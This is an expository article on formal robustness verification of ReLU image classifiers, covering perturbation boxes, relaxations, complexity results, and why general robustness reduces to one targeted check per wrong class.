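# Targeted and general robustness verification of image classifiers

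## Image classifiers, perturbation boxes and what a verifier decides

Robustness verification means proving that no small change to an input alters a neural network's answer. For an image classifier, a network that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, the change is usually a slight brightening or darkening of each pixel. Classifiers trained only for accuracy often misclassify the altered image, even when it looks almost the same as the original. A verifier is a program that searches for an altered image that the classifier gets wrong and, if there is none, tries to prove that none exists. Verification can be targeted, covering one specified wrong class, or general, covering all of them at once.

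### From pixels to a predicted class

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 784 numbers, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. The network passes this vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to every number in the result:

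h_next = max(0, W·h + b)

The ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The last layer has no ReLU and outputs K numbers, called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit (the argmax rule). Suppose the image shows a 7, and the network gives a logit of 6.2 to the class "7", 5.9 to the class "1" and less to the other eight. The network correctly predicts 7, with a margin of 0.3 over the class "1".

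Verification happens after training, when the network's weights are constants, so every step of the computation is linear except the ReLUs. This also holds for most image networks, since their standard building blocks, convolution and average pooling, are linear maps.

### The perturbation box

A verifier needs an exact statement of which changes count as small. The most common choice lets every pixel move by at most ε, independently of the others, as long as it stays a valid pixel value. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used this definition, which for pixel values between 0 and 1 comes to

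B(x) = { x′ : max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε) for every pixel i }

The set B(x) is the perturbation box, and the outer max and min clip it to the valid range. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) omits the clip and bounds only the distance from the original image. Without the clip, a verifier may report an invalid image, such as one with a pixel darker than black.

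For MNIST a common value is ε = 0.1. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can then take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, while a black pixel can only rise to 0.1. Just 784 pairs of inequalities define the box, but it contains a huge number of images. If pixels can take only the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, each has at least 26 permitted values, so the box holds at least 26^784 images, or about 10^1109. Verifiers usually treat the box as continuous, which adds all the values in between.

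The box is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the set of images that look the same as the original. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which takes the image far outside the box, though a person would hardly notice.

### Proof or counterexample

Running the network on one image from the box shows only how it classifies that image. For this reason, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, regard ordinary testing as insufficient for safety-critical uses. An attack is better than random testing at finding misclassified images. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves them back into the box whenever they leave it. If PGD finds a misclassified image,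 that image is a counterexample and proves that the network is not robust on the box. If PGD fails, the box may still contain a counterexample that the search missed.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often an attack misses a counterexample that exists. On one MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1, PGD found a misclassified image for 4.11% of the test set. Their verifier found one for 4.38% and proved that the remaining test images had none, so PGD had missed a counterexample for 27 of the 10,000 images. The gap was wider for a larger box. For a network of the same architecture trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found counterexamples for 39.22% of the images, while the exact figure was 48.98%.

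Verifiers normally search for a violation of the property. In the yearly competition for these tools, each task file describes what a counterexample would be, and a tool proves the property by showing that nothing fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a claim that none exists depends on all of the verifier's reasoning. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore ask the one reporting a violation to produce a valid counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a right answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

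A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a network robust when it is not. Soundness usually refers to the network as a mathematical function computed with exact real arithmetic. Computers round, so a proof about the function may not hold for the program that runs it. The result can also depend on the number format. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited such differences to build networks that passed verification and then behaved differently once deployed. They built these networks deliberately, as an adversary would, so the result doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way.

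### Lower bounds and relaxations

If the smallest margin for a wrong class anywhere in the box is positive, that class scores below the true class on every image in the box. Computing this minimum exactly is often too slow, but a positive lower bound is enough for a proof. A negative lower bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive, as Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*. The margin of any image in the box gives an upper bound on the minimum, and if that margin is negative, the image is a counterexample. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that tightens both bounds and stops as soon as either one determines the sign of the minimum.

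Lower bounds come from relaxations. A relaxation is an easier problem that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. Its minimum is therefore never higher than the true minimum, which makes it a valid lower bound.

The relaxation that takes the least computation passes an interval for each number through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example of the precision this loses. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and a layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which each range from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, but the intervals don't record that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs. If the margin were 3 + y₁ + y₂, its true minimum would be 1 and the network would be robust, but the interval bound of −1 would be too low to prove it.

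A verifier that relies on a relaxation alone is *incomplete*, meaning it may return "unknown". A *complete* verifier, given enough time, settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. In practice people set time limits, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier then also leaves some cases open. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more of them if it runs longer.

### Stable and unstable ReLUs

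The ReLUs largely determine how loose a relaxation is and how much work an exact answer takes. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, p − q + c), where p and q are pixels with original values 0.5 and 0.3, and c is a constant. With ε = 0.1, p − q ranges from 0 to 0.4 within the box.

- If c = 0.1, the input to the ReLU lies between 0.1 and 0.5. It is always positive, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged and the neuron is *stably active*.
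- If c = −0.5, the input lies between −0.5 and −0.1. The output is always 0 and the neuron is *stably inactive*.
- If c = −0.2, the input lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Some images in the box switch the neuron on and others leave it off, so the ReLU is *unstable*.

A stable ReLU acts as a linear function within the box, so only unstable ReLUs make the problem non-linear. A common relaxation replaces each unstable ReLU with a triangle. If v is the input in the last case, the relaxed output can lie anywhere between max(0, v) and the line 0.5(v + 0.2), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. At v = 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.1.

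Replacing the unstable ReLUs with triangles turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. However, the result is only a lower bound on the smallest margin.

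To get the exact minimum, one can give each unstable ReLU an extra variable that is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and solves the resulting linear program for a lower bound. If the bound isn't good enough, the solver picks one of these variables, creates one subproblem with it set to 0 and another with it set to 1, and repeats the procedure on each. A subproblem whose bound is positive needs no further splitting.

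### Why an exact answer can be expensive

Each unstable ReLU doubles the number of on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted in *Reluplex* that a naive case split over n ReLUs can produce 2^n subproblems, and that such growth occurs in practice. The MNIST classifier for which PGD had missed 27 images has 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were possibly unstable for an average test image, enough for about 10^36 patterns. Yet Tjeng and colleagues' solver took about 3.5 seconds per image and explored fewer than two subproblems on average, because good bounds ruled out nearly all the patterns at the start. A second network with the same architecture but different training had about 546 possibly unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds on average, so the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to difficulty.

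No cleverness with bounds is likely to remove the worst case. Katz and colleagues are the origin of the result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. For a problem of this class a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them. Their argument translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a network. In 3-SAT one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, a group of three conditions, contains at least one that is true. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

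1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its three conditions holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies them all. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether some input produces that sum could quickly solve 3-SAT.

The original proof had gaps. For example, it did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired it by guessing the state of each ReLU instead of the input, which leaves only a linear program to solve. They also showed that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and a single output, but can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving robustness is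 the complementary problem, which Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, showed to be co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and perturbation boxes. Shrinking the box doesn't make the worst case easy, because *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for every input region that contains an open set, however small.

Verification still takes a noticeable amount of computing time with current tools. The best performers at the 2026 competition combine branch and bound with fast computation of bounds on graphics processors. The proposer of one benchmark ran the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness tasks from six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool ran out of time on 2,994 tasks, about 5%. For one of the networks the share was 14%, even though all six were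 trained with a method meant to make them provably robust.

All of this applies to both targeted and general verification. Targeted verification checks whether any image in the perturbation box makes the classifier predict one specified wrong class, while general verification checks whether any image in the box makes it predict any wrong class.

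## The two questions, and why only one is a linear condition

Let z_k(x′) be the logit that the network gives to class k on an image x′, and let y be the true class of the original image x. The margin over a wrong class t is

m_t(x′) = z_y(x′) − z_t(x′)

If the margin is negative, t scores higher than y on that image. Targeted and general robustness are both claims about the signs of these margins on every image in the perturbation box B(x). General robustness covers every wrong class instead of just one, which changes the logical form of the search for a counterexample.

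### General robustness

A network is generally robust at x if it predicts y on every image in the box, which means that y has to beat every other class:

m_k(x′) > 0 for every image x′ in B(x) and every wrong class k

With ten classes, that makes nine inequalities per image. A counterexample needs to break only one of them, and it doesn't matter which.

Equivalently, the network is generally robust if the smallest margin over all images in the box and all wrong classes is positive. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define robustness this way in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. Boyer and colleagues, who call the property "full robustness", minimise over the images separately for each wrong class and then take the smallest of the K − 1 results, which gives the same number.

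Definitions also differ in whether they compare the network's output with its label for x or with the correct label. Katz and colleagues require every image in the box to get the same label as x, even if that label is wrong. A network that classifies a certain 7 as a 1 throughout the box therefore meets their definition. If the definition uses the correct label instead, a misclassified x is already a counterexample and there is nothing left to verify. Boyer and colleagues start only from images that the network classifies correctly, and for those images the two definitions agree.

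### Two versions of targeted robustness

Targeted robustness requires that one wrong class t, the target, never wins. Winning can mean two things, and papers use the same terms for both.

In the *pairwise* version, t must never beat the true class. A violation is an image in the box with

z_t(x′) > z_y(x′)

This is one linear inequality in the logits, and the scores of the remaining classes play no part in it.

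In the *top-class* version, the network must never predict t. A violation is then an image on which t beats every other class, not only y:

z_t(x′) > z_k(x′) for every class k other than t

These are K − 1 linear inequalities, and the image has to satisfy all of them at once.

Suppose the network gives some image in the box a logit of 0 for y, 1 for t and 2 for a third class u. The image violates the pairwise version, because t has a higher logit than y, but not the top-class version, because the network predicts u. Any image that violates the top-class version also violates the pairwise version, because if t has the highest logit, it has a higher logit than y. So pairwise robustness is the stronger guarantee, and it can fail for a class that the network never predicts anywhere in the box.

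In both versions, a network is generally robust exactly when it is robust against every wrong class. The distinction between targeted and general robustness therefore matters only to someone who wants a guarantee about particular mistakes.

Boyer and colleagues use the pairwise version. So do Chiu and Zhang (2023) in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, where they call the search for a violation a "semi-targeted attack". It is only partly targeted because the attacker chooses t but succeeds as soon as t scores higher than y, even if a third class scores highest. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021) use the top-class version in *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, where they call a network "j-robust" if it never predicts class j within the box. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020),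 an overlapping group, had used the same term for the pairwise version in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, where a network is j-robust if j always scores below the original class.

Work on attacks usually uses the top-class meaning. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) describe a targeted attack as one that makes the network output a particular wrong label, and an untargeted attack as one that makes it output any label other than the original. They remark that untargeted examples are easier to find, as expected, since every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

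*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an influential paper, mixes the two versions. It introduced the term "targeted robustness" and explained it as a guarantee that the network maps no input in a region to the target label, which is the top-class version. But the formula Gopinath and colleagues gave their solver is satisfied by any input on which the target scores at least as high as the correct label, and such an input violates the pairwise version. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the top-class guarantee follows, because the pairwise one is stronger. If the solver finds one, the network may still never predict the target, because, as the paper acknowledges, the target need not have the highest score.

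This affects how to read their results on MNIST. They examined ten regions, each built around a dense cluster of images of the same digit. In eight of these, the solver found, for each of the nine wrong digits, an input on which that digit scores at least as high as the correct one. This doesn't mean an attacker could make the network output any digit they liked.

Most verifiers work with the pairwise version because it involves only one margin. From here on, "targeted robustness" means the pairwise version unless stated otherwise.

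### An example with one pixel

A very small network is enough to show how the targeted and general answers can differ. Its input is a single pixel x on a scale from −1 to 1. The original image is x = 0 and ε = 1, so the perturbation box is the whole interval [−1, 1]. The hidden layer has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

Both are unstable within the box. The output layer gives logits to the true class y and three wrong classes a, b and c:

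- y = 2 + h₁
- a = 0.5 + 2h₁
- b = 0.25 + 2h₂
- c = −2 + h₁ + h₂

Subtracting gives the three margins:

- y − a = 1.5 − h₁
- y − b = 1.75 + h₁ − 2h₂
- y − c = 4 − h₂

Each margin is a straight line on either side of x = 0, so its smallest value must occur at x = −1, 0 or 1.

| | x = −1 | x = 0 (original) | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (y, a, b, c) | (2, 0.5, 2.25, −1) | (2, 0.5, 0.25, −2) | (3, 2.5, 0.25, −1) |
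| Margin over a | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.5** |
| Margin over b | **−0.25** | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Margin over c | **3** | 4 | 4 |
| Prediction | b | y | y |

The smallest margins are 0.5 over a, −0.25 over b and 3 over c. The network is therefore robust against a and c but not against b, so it is not generally robust. The counterexamples are the images with x below −0.875, where 1.75 − 2h₂ is negative. On these images b has the highest logit of all four classes, so they violate both versions of targeted robustness.

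On the original image, a is the runner-up, with a logit of 0.5 against 0.25 for b. But b wins on some perturbed images and a never does, so the original scores alone aren't enough to identify the dangerous class.

### Why the search for any wrong class is not linear

A verifier searches for an input whose logit vector falls in the set that violates the property. A single linear inequality, such as z_t ≥ z_y, defines a half-space, which is all the vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Several inequalities joined by "and" define the intersection of their half-spaces. This intersection is always convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Inequalities joined by "or" define the union of their half-spaces, which need not be convex.

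General robustness requires the logit of the correct class y to exceed the logit of every wrong class, so the logit vectors that satisfy it form a convex set. It is violated when at least one wrong class has a higher logit than y, so the vectors that violate it form a union of K − 1 half-spaces. For the top-class version of targeted robustness, the violating vectors form a convex set and the satisfying vectors form a union of K − 1 half-spaces.

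| Property | To satisfy it | To violate it | Is the violating set convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, pairwise | one inequality | one inequality | yes |
| Targeted, top-class | K − 1 inequalities, "or" | K − 1 inequalities, "and" | yes |
| General | K − 1 inequalities, "and" | K − 1 inequalities, "or" | no, if K is at least 3 |

Two points are enough to prove that the set of logit vectors that violate general robustness isn't convex. With three classes in the order (y, a, b), where y is the correct class, the logit vectors (0, 1, −3) and (0, −3, 1) give the wrong predictions a and b, respectively. Their midpoint is (0, −1, −1), where y has the highest logit and the prediction is correct. So the segment between two violations passes through a vector that is not a violation.

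It follows that no list of linear constraints describes the violations, however long the list is. If two vectors u and v satisfy a linear constraint c·z ≤ d, then so does their midpoint, because

c·(u + v)/2 = (c·u + c·v)/2 ≤ d

Any list that admits both misclassified vectors therefore also admits (0, −1, −1), which a solver could return as a false counterexample. Adding real-valued helper variables doesn't help, because the constraints then describe a convex set in a larger space, and dropping the helper variables leaves a convex set of logits. Restricting some helper variables to whole numbers does help, because a set of separate whole numbers isn't convex.

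A useful convex relaxation of the "or", analogous to the triangle relaxation of a ReLU, has to use bounds on how high and how low each logit can go within the box. Without these bounds, the smallest convex set that contains all the violations is the entire space, so a relaxation based on it would rule out nothing. For example, (0, −100, −100), where both wrong classes are far behind, is the midpoint of the misclassified vectors (0, 1, −201) and (0, −201, 1). The same construction works for every vector.

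The difficulty also arises with logits that a network produces. If we raise the constant in the logit of a from 0.5 to 1.25 in the one-pixel network, class a now wins at x = 1, with 3.25 against 3, while b still wins at x = −1 and y still wins at x = 0. The counterexamples form two separate groups at opposite ends of the box, one for each wrong class.

#### What solvers accept

Many verifiers take the violation as a single convex set. *Reluplex*, which Gopinath and colleagues used, accepts a conjunction of linear equations and certain piecewise-linear constraints, which cover the ReLUs. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) defines verification as checking whether any input in one convex polytope (an intersection of half-spaces) leads to an output in another. *DNNV* (2021), a framework for translating properties between tools, converts linear conditions joined by "and" into one such polytope, with one inequality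 per condition. Both versions of targeted robustness fit this format, but general robustness with three or more classes doesn't.

Putting all K − 1 violated inequalities into a single query would be a mistake, because the solver would then search for an image on which *every* wrong class beats y. No such image exists for the one-pixel network, since c never beats y. The solver would correctly report that the query has no solution, and a careless user would conclude that the network is robust, although x = −1 is a counterexample.

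The same obstacle appears when a solver optimises a number instead of looking for a feasible point. For the pairwise version, it minimises the single linear expression z_y − z_t. The top-class version needs one additional variable s:

maximise s subject to s ≤ z_t − z_k for every class k other than t

At the optimum, s is the lead of t over its strongest rival, and if s is positive, the network predicts t on some image in the box. This encoding needs no binary variables beyond those for the ReLUs. For general robustness, s would instead be the lead of the strongest wrong class over y. That requires s ≤ z_k − z_y for *at least one* wrong class k, which is again an "or" of linear conditions.

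Like the condition on the outputs, an unstable ReLU involves an "or", since it is either on or off. Complete verifiers are built to split ReLUs into these two cases, but they commonly don't split the output condition. The three usual workarounds are to run one check per wrong class, add binary variables that select a class, or add layers to the network that compute the smallest margin.

Software often hides this step from the user. Vehicle, for example, is a language for writing properties of neural networks. In its tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, the user states once that, for every valid image within ε, the correct digit scores higher than every other digit. When the user runs the example on two MNIST images, the program reports nine completed queries for each image, one fewer than the number of classes.

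With only two classes, general robustness and both versions of targeted robustness are the same property. There is one wrong class, so the "or" has a single term, and that class is the prediction exactly when it scores higher than y.

### Ties and strict inequalities

In the one-pixel network, the image x = −0.875 gives y and b the same logit, 2. With a slightly smaller box, ε = 0.875, this image would lie on the edge and the smallest margin would be exactly 0. Papers use different conventions for whether the network would then count as robust.

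Boyer and colleagues require only that the margin be at least 0, so for them a tie counts as robust. Ren and colleagues, Chiu and Zhang, and the Vehicle tutorial all require a positive margin, which makes a tie a failure. Wan and colleagues say explicitly that an image with more than one highest logit admits an adversarial example. Guo and colleagues instead give a tie to whichever class comes first in the list, as does Wurm (2026) in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. The network then always predicts exactly one class, but robustness can depend on the order of the classes. At x = −0.875, for example, the network predicts y if y comes before b, and b otherwise.

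The network is robust under every convention if the smallest margin is positive and under none if it is negative, so the conventions disagree only when it is exactly 0. The margin always attains its minimum over the box because the box includes its edges and a ReLU network is continuous.

Linear and mixed-integer solvers normally accept only non-strict inequalities (≤ or ≥). A problem with strict inequalities may have no best solution because, for example, there is no smallest number greater than 0. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same distinction geometrically. A polytope is by default a closed set, which includes its boundary, so its complement is open and excludes that boundary.

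The solver can search directly for an image with z_t ≥ z_y, which is a violation if a tie counts as a failure. If a tie counts as robust, a violation requires z_t > z_y, which the solver can't accept. The usual remedy is to search for z_t ≥ z_y anyway. That search still covers every violation, so a proof that no solution exists remains valid. However, the solver may return a tie. With ε = 0.875, it would return x = −0.875 as a counterexample against b, although Boyer and colleagues would count the network as robust.

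One can also treat strict inequalities exactly by replacing each condition u > v with u ≥ v + s, adding the limit s ≤ 1, and maximising s. The strict system has a solution if and only if the maximum is positive. Strictness therefore doesn't affect how hard the problem is in theory. Wurm (2024) relied on the fact that systems mixing strict and non-strict linear inequalities can still be solved in polynomial time. According to the 2026 paper, its classification doesn't depend on which kind the property uses.

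Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, and rounding is likely to matter more. Solvers use limited precision and accept constraints that hold up to a small tolerance, often around one millionth. A computed margin closer to zero than that is weak evidence for or against robustness.

### Equally hard, up to the number of classes

Although general robustness is a stronger requirement than targeted robustness, deciding it takes at most K − 1 times as long in the worst case. A program that decides targeted robustness can decide general robustness by running once for each wrong class. Conversely, a program for general robustness can decide in a single run whether t ever beats y if we first delete every output except those of y and t. This leaves a two-class network, for which the two problems are identical. In the one-pixel example, deleting the outputs a and c turns the general problem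 into the targeted problem for b. An algorithm that was always fast for one problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for the other.

The problem is already hard with two classes, as a network in Wurm's 2026 paper shows. Like the translation of 3-SAT described earlier, the network outputs the number of satisfied clauses, but it also handles inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For a variable with input q, it computes 2(q − ½) for "true" and 2(½ − q) for "false", both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At most one of these values can be positive, so a fractional input never satisfies more clauses than the true-or-false assignment it rounds to. If no assignment satisfies all m clauses of a formula, the output is therefore at most m − 1.

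Let this output be the logit of t, and let y have the constant logit m − ½. Then the logit of t exceeds that of y on some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Take the image whose pixels are all ½ and set ε = ½, so the box contains every image with pixels between 0 and 1. On the all-½ image, neither "true" nor "false" has a positive value for any variable, so the output is 0 and the network predicts y. So the network is robust against the single class t exactly when the formula has no solution.

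Adding classes to such a problem adds little work by comparison. In Wurm's 2024 proof, the certificate of a violation consists of the state of each ReLU and the index of one violated inequality. With n unstable ReLUs and K classes, a naive search covers up to 2ⁿ cases for a targeted problem and (K − 1)·2ⁿ for a general one. The general problem therefore multiplies the number of cases by 9 for ten classes and by 999 for a thousand, about as much as adding three and ten unstable ReLUs, respectively.

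Networks without ReLUs are another indication that the choice of class isn't what makes the problem difficult. If every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, the whole network is linear. The search for a counterexample is still an "or" over the wrong classes, but checking each class is now a linear program. Wurm showed in 2024 that robustness is decidable in polynomial time for such networks.

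The same paper calls general robustness "classification robustness" and compares it with two properties that limit how much the outputs change, instead of constraining their order. *Standard robustness* requires that no output change by more than a fixed amount δ within the box. *Lipschitz robustness* replaces δ with a constant L times the distance from the original image. All three properties are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and perturbation boxes.

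A standard robustness problem can be rewritten as a general robustness problem, and vice versa, by using a somewhat larger network. To express standard robustness as general robustness, the larger network computes how much each original output has changed from its value on the original image, and outputs each change twice, once with each sign. It also has one output with the constant value δ. If we treat all of these outputs as classes, the constant class has the highest score throughout the box exactly when no original output changes by more than δ. If the original network has ten outputs, the new problem has 21 classes.

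The opposite translation turns a condition on many classes into a condition on one number. We compute how far each wrong class is ahead of y, replace negative values with 0, and add up the results. The network is generally robust exactly when this sum is 0 for every image in the box.

In 2026 Wurm explained why so many of these problems are equally hard. In each, the question is whether some linear condition on the outputs holds for *every* input to a fixed network. More classes make the condition longer but don't change the form of the question. A backdoor is a small patch of pixel values that makes the network predict one chosen class on every image that carries it, so looking for one raises a different kind of question, whether a patch *exists* that works for *every* image. Wurm proved that this problem, despite involving only one target class, is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy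 if the patch's pixel values come from a finite list. The hierarchy ranks problems by how often "exists" and "for every" alternate. Unless it collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely, no polynomial number of robustness checks can solve the backdoor problem.

In practice, running K − 1 targeted checks per image can still take too long. Boyer and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a collection of photographs much larger than MNIST, comes in versions with about 1,000 and 21,000 classes. At one minute per targeted check, verifying a single image from the 1,000-class version would take almost 17 hours.

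## A separate check for each wrong class

The most direct way to verify general robustness is to solve one targeted problem, or per-class check, for each of the K − 1 wrong classes and combine the answers. If the individual checks are exact, so is the combined answer. Each check puts a single linear condition on the logits, so any verifier that accepts a convex set of violations can run it unchanged. The checks don't depend on each other's results and can run in parallel, as Guo and colleagues point out. A counterexample for any one class disproves general robustness.

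Separate checks can also show which mistakes are possible. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified part of a fault detector for satellites. Its two small networks each sort processed sensor readings into four classes: no anomaly, or an anomaly at one of three urgency levels. For each set of readings, they used Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex, to run three queries, one for each class other than the original. In one case, noise could make the network report the middle urgency level instead of the lowest, which is a smaller error than missing the anomaly. Because they had a separate result for each class, they could also count only confusions between "anomaly" and "no anomaly", which improved the robustness rates.

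### Why the combined answer is exact

General robustness depends on the smallest margin over all images in the box and all wrong classes. One can search for this minimum image by image or class by class:

min over x′ of ( min over k of m_k(x′) ) = min over k of ( min over x′ of m_k(x′) )

The left side of the equation, p, equals the right side, q, because each is at most the other. Some image in the box and some class k* give the margin p. The smallest margin for k* over the whole box is at most p, so q ≤ p. Likewise, some class and some image x* give the margin q, and the smallest margin on x* is at most q, so p ≤ q.

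In the one-pixel network, the smallest margins on the images x = −1, 0 and 1 are −0.25, 1.5 and 0.5. The smallest margins for the classes a, b and c are 0.5, −0.25 and 3. Both lists have the same minimum, −0.25.

The equation proves the reduction for pairwise checks. It also holds for top-class checks, because any image the network misclassifies as class t is a counterexample in the check for t, and every counterexample in a top-class check is a misclassified image. Guo and colleagues state the top-class version as a theorem. They call it straightforward, but write that they knew of no earlier statement of it.

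The top-class proof assumes that every image has exactly one predicted class. Suppose a network gives classes a and b identical logits on some image, both higher than y's. With strict inequalities, both top-class checks pass because neither class beats all the others, even though y is not the top class. Guo and colleagues' tie rule, which picks the first class in the list, avoids this. Counting a tie for first place as a win for t also works. Pairwise checks don't have the problem because they compare t only with y.

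The top-class check for t can't be split further into one comparison per rival, because t may beat each rival on some image without beating them all on the same one. The check looks for the image that maximizes t's smallest lead over its rivals, and swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum can change the result.

The general verdict is the same whichever version the checks use, so a verifier can use the simpler pairwise one. A pairwise counterexample for t may be an image that the network assigns to a third class, but that image is still misclassified.

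### The smallest distortion

The same reduction applies if we ask how large ε has to be before the network fails. Let r_t be the smallest ε for which the box contains an image where t scores at least as high as y. Let r be the smallest ε for which this happens for any wrong class. Then

r = min over t of r_t

As the box grows, the first image on which y loses its lead must be one on which some particular class catches up.

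If we ignore the limits on pixel values in the one-pixel network, the logit for a equals the logit for y at x = 1.5, the logit for b does at x = −0.875, and the logit for c does at x = −4. The three targeted distortions are therefore 1.5, 0.875 and 4, and the general distortion is the smallest of these, 0.875. At x = −4, y and c have logits of 2, but b has a logit of 8.25. The network doesn't predict c for any x, so with top-class checks the distortion for c becomes infinite. The minimum is still 0.875.

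Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* to create test problems with known answers. They built small ReLU networks with 50 inputs and five classes. For each of the four wrong classes, they solved a MILP that minimises the distortion, and they took the smallest of the four results. The problem is robust for any ε below that value and has a counterexample for any ε above it. When they set ε to 0.999 times the exact value, several verifiers reported counterexamples that don't exist. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false reports in their tests to numerical tolerances.

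### Combining the answers

The checks form a loop:

1. Pick a wrong class that is still unchecked and run its check.
2. If the check finds a counterexample, stop and answer "not robust".
3. If the check proves that there is none, or ends without a result, return to step 1 while any class is left.
4. When no class is left, answer "robust" if every check ended in a proof, and "unknown" otherwise.

The loop continues after an inconclusive check because a later class may still have a counterexample. It is sound if the verifier it calls is sound, and complete if that verifier is complete. An "unknown" result can still narrow down the possible errors. If eight of nine pairwise checks end in a proof and the ninth runs out of time, any misclassified image in the box must be assigned to the ninth class, because no other wrong class can outscore y. A user who wants to find every class that can outscore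 y has to keep the loop running after the first counterexample.

At least one widely used verifier applied this rule incorrectly. Troxell and colleagues found the bug with VeriStress-GT, their framework for generating test problems. They withhold the verifier's name because their paper was under anonymous review. The error was in an optional first stage that passes the problem to a MILP solver. This stage checked the terms of the "or" one by one but appeared to return only the last term's result. For the one-pixel network with the classes in the order a, b, c, it would find a counterexample for b, find none for c, and report that no counterexample exists. It would give the right answer if the order were a, c, b.

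This is the most harmful kind of error a verifier can make, since it tells the user that a network has been proved robust when it isn't. The bug appeared only if an earlier term had a counterexample, the last one had none, and the optional stage was switched on. Such a bug can go unnoticed on ordinary benchmarks because nobody knows the right answers in advance. The test that exposed it used values of ε above the exact distortion. When ε is just above that distortion, usually only one class has a counterexample, and with four wrong classes in arbitrary order, that class comes last only a quarter of the time. The developers have since corrected the routine, which now follows the rule in the loop above.

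### All the margins in one matrix

Separate checks don't have to be separate runs of a program. Verifiers based on bound propagation, which pass linear bounds through the network layer by layer, can process all the wrong classes together. The last layer computes the logits as z = W·h + d, where h is the output of the last hidden layer and d a vector of constants. To get the margins, we multiply the logits by a matrix M with one row per wrong class. Each row has 1 in the column of the true class, −1 in the column of the wrong class, and 0 elsewhere. With the logits in the order (y, a, b, c), the matrix for the one-pixel network is

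```
M =  1  −1   0   0
     1   0  −1   0
     1   0   0  −1
```

The margins are then M·z = (M·W)·h + M·d. Since M·W and M·d are constants, they can replace W and d in the network's last layer. In the example, the new layer computes 1.5 − h₁, 1.75 + h₁ − 2h₂ and 4 − h₂, the three margins from before.

Szász and colleagues set up their verification problem in this way, except that they subtract every logit, including the true class's own, from the true class's logit, which adds a row that is always 0. This row doesn't affect the result in their version, which requires each output to be at least 0, but a verifier that requires positive margins must leave it out.

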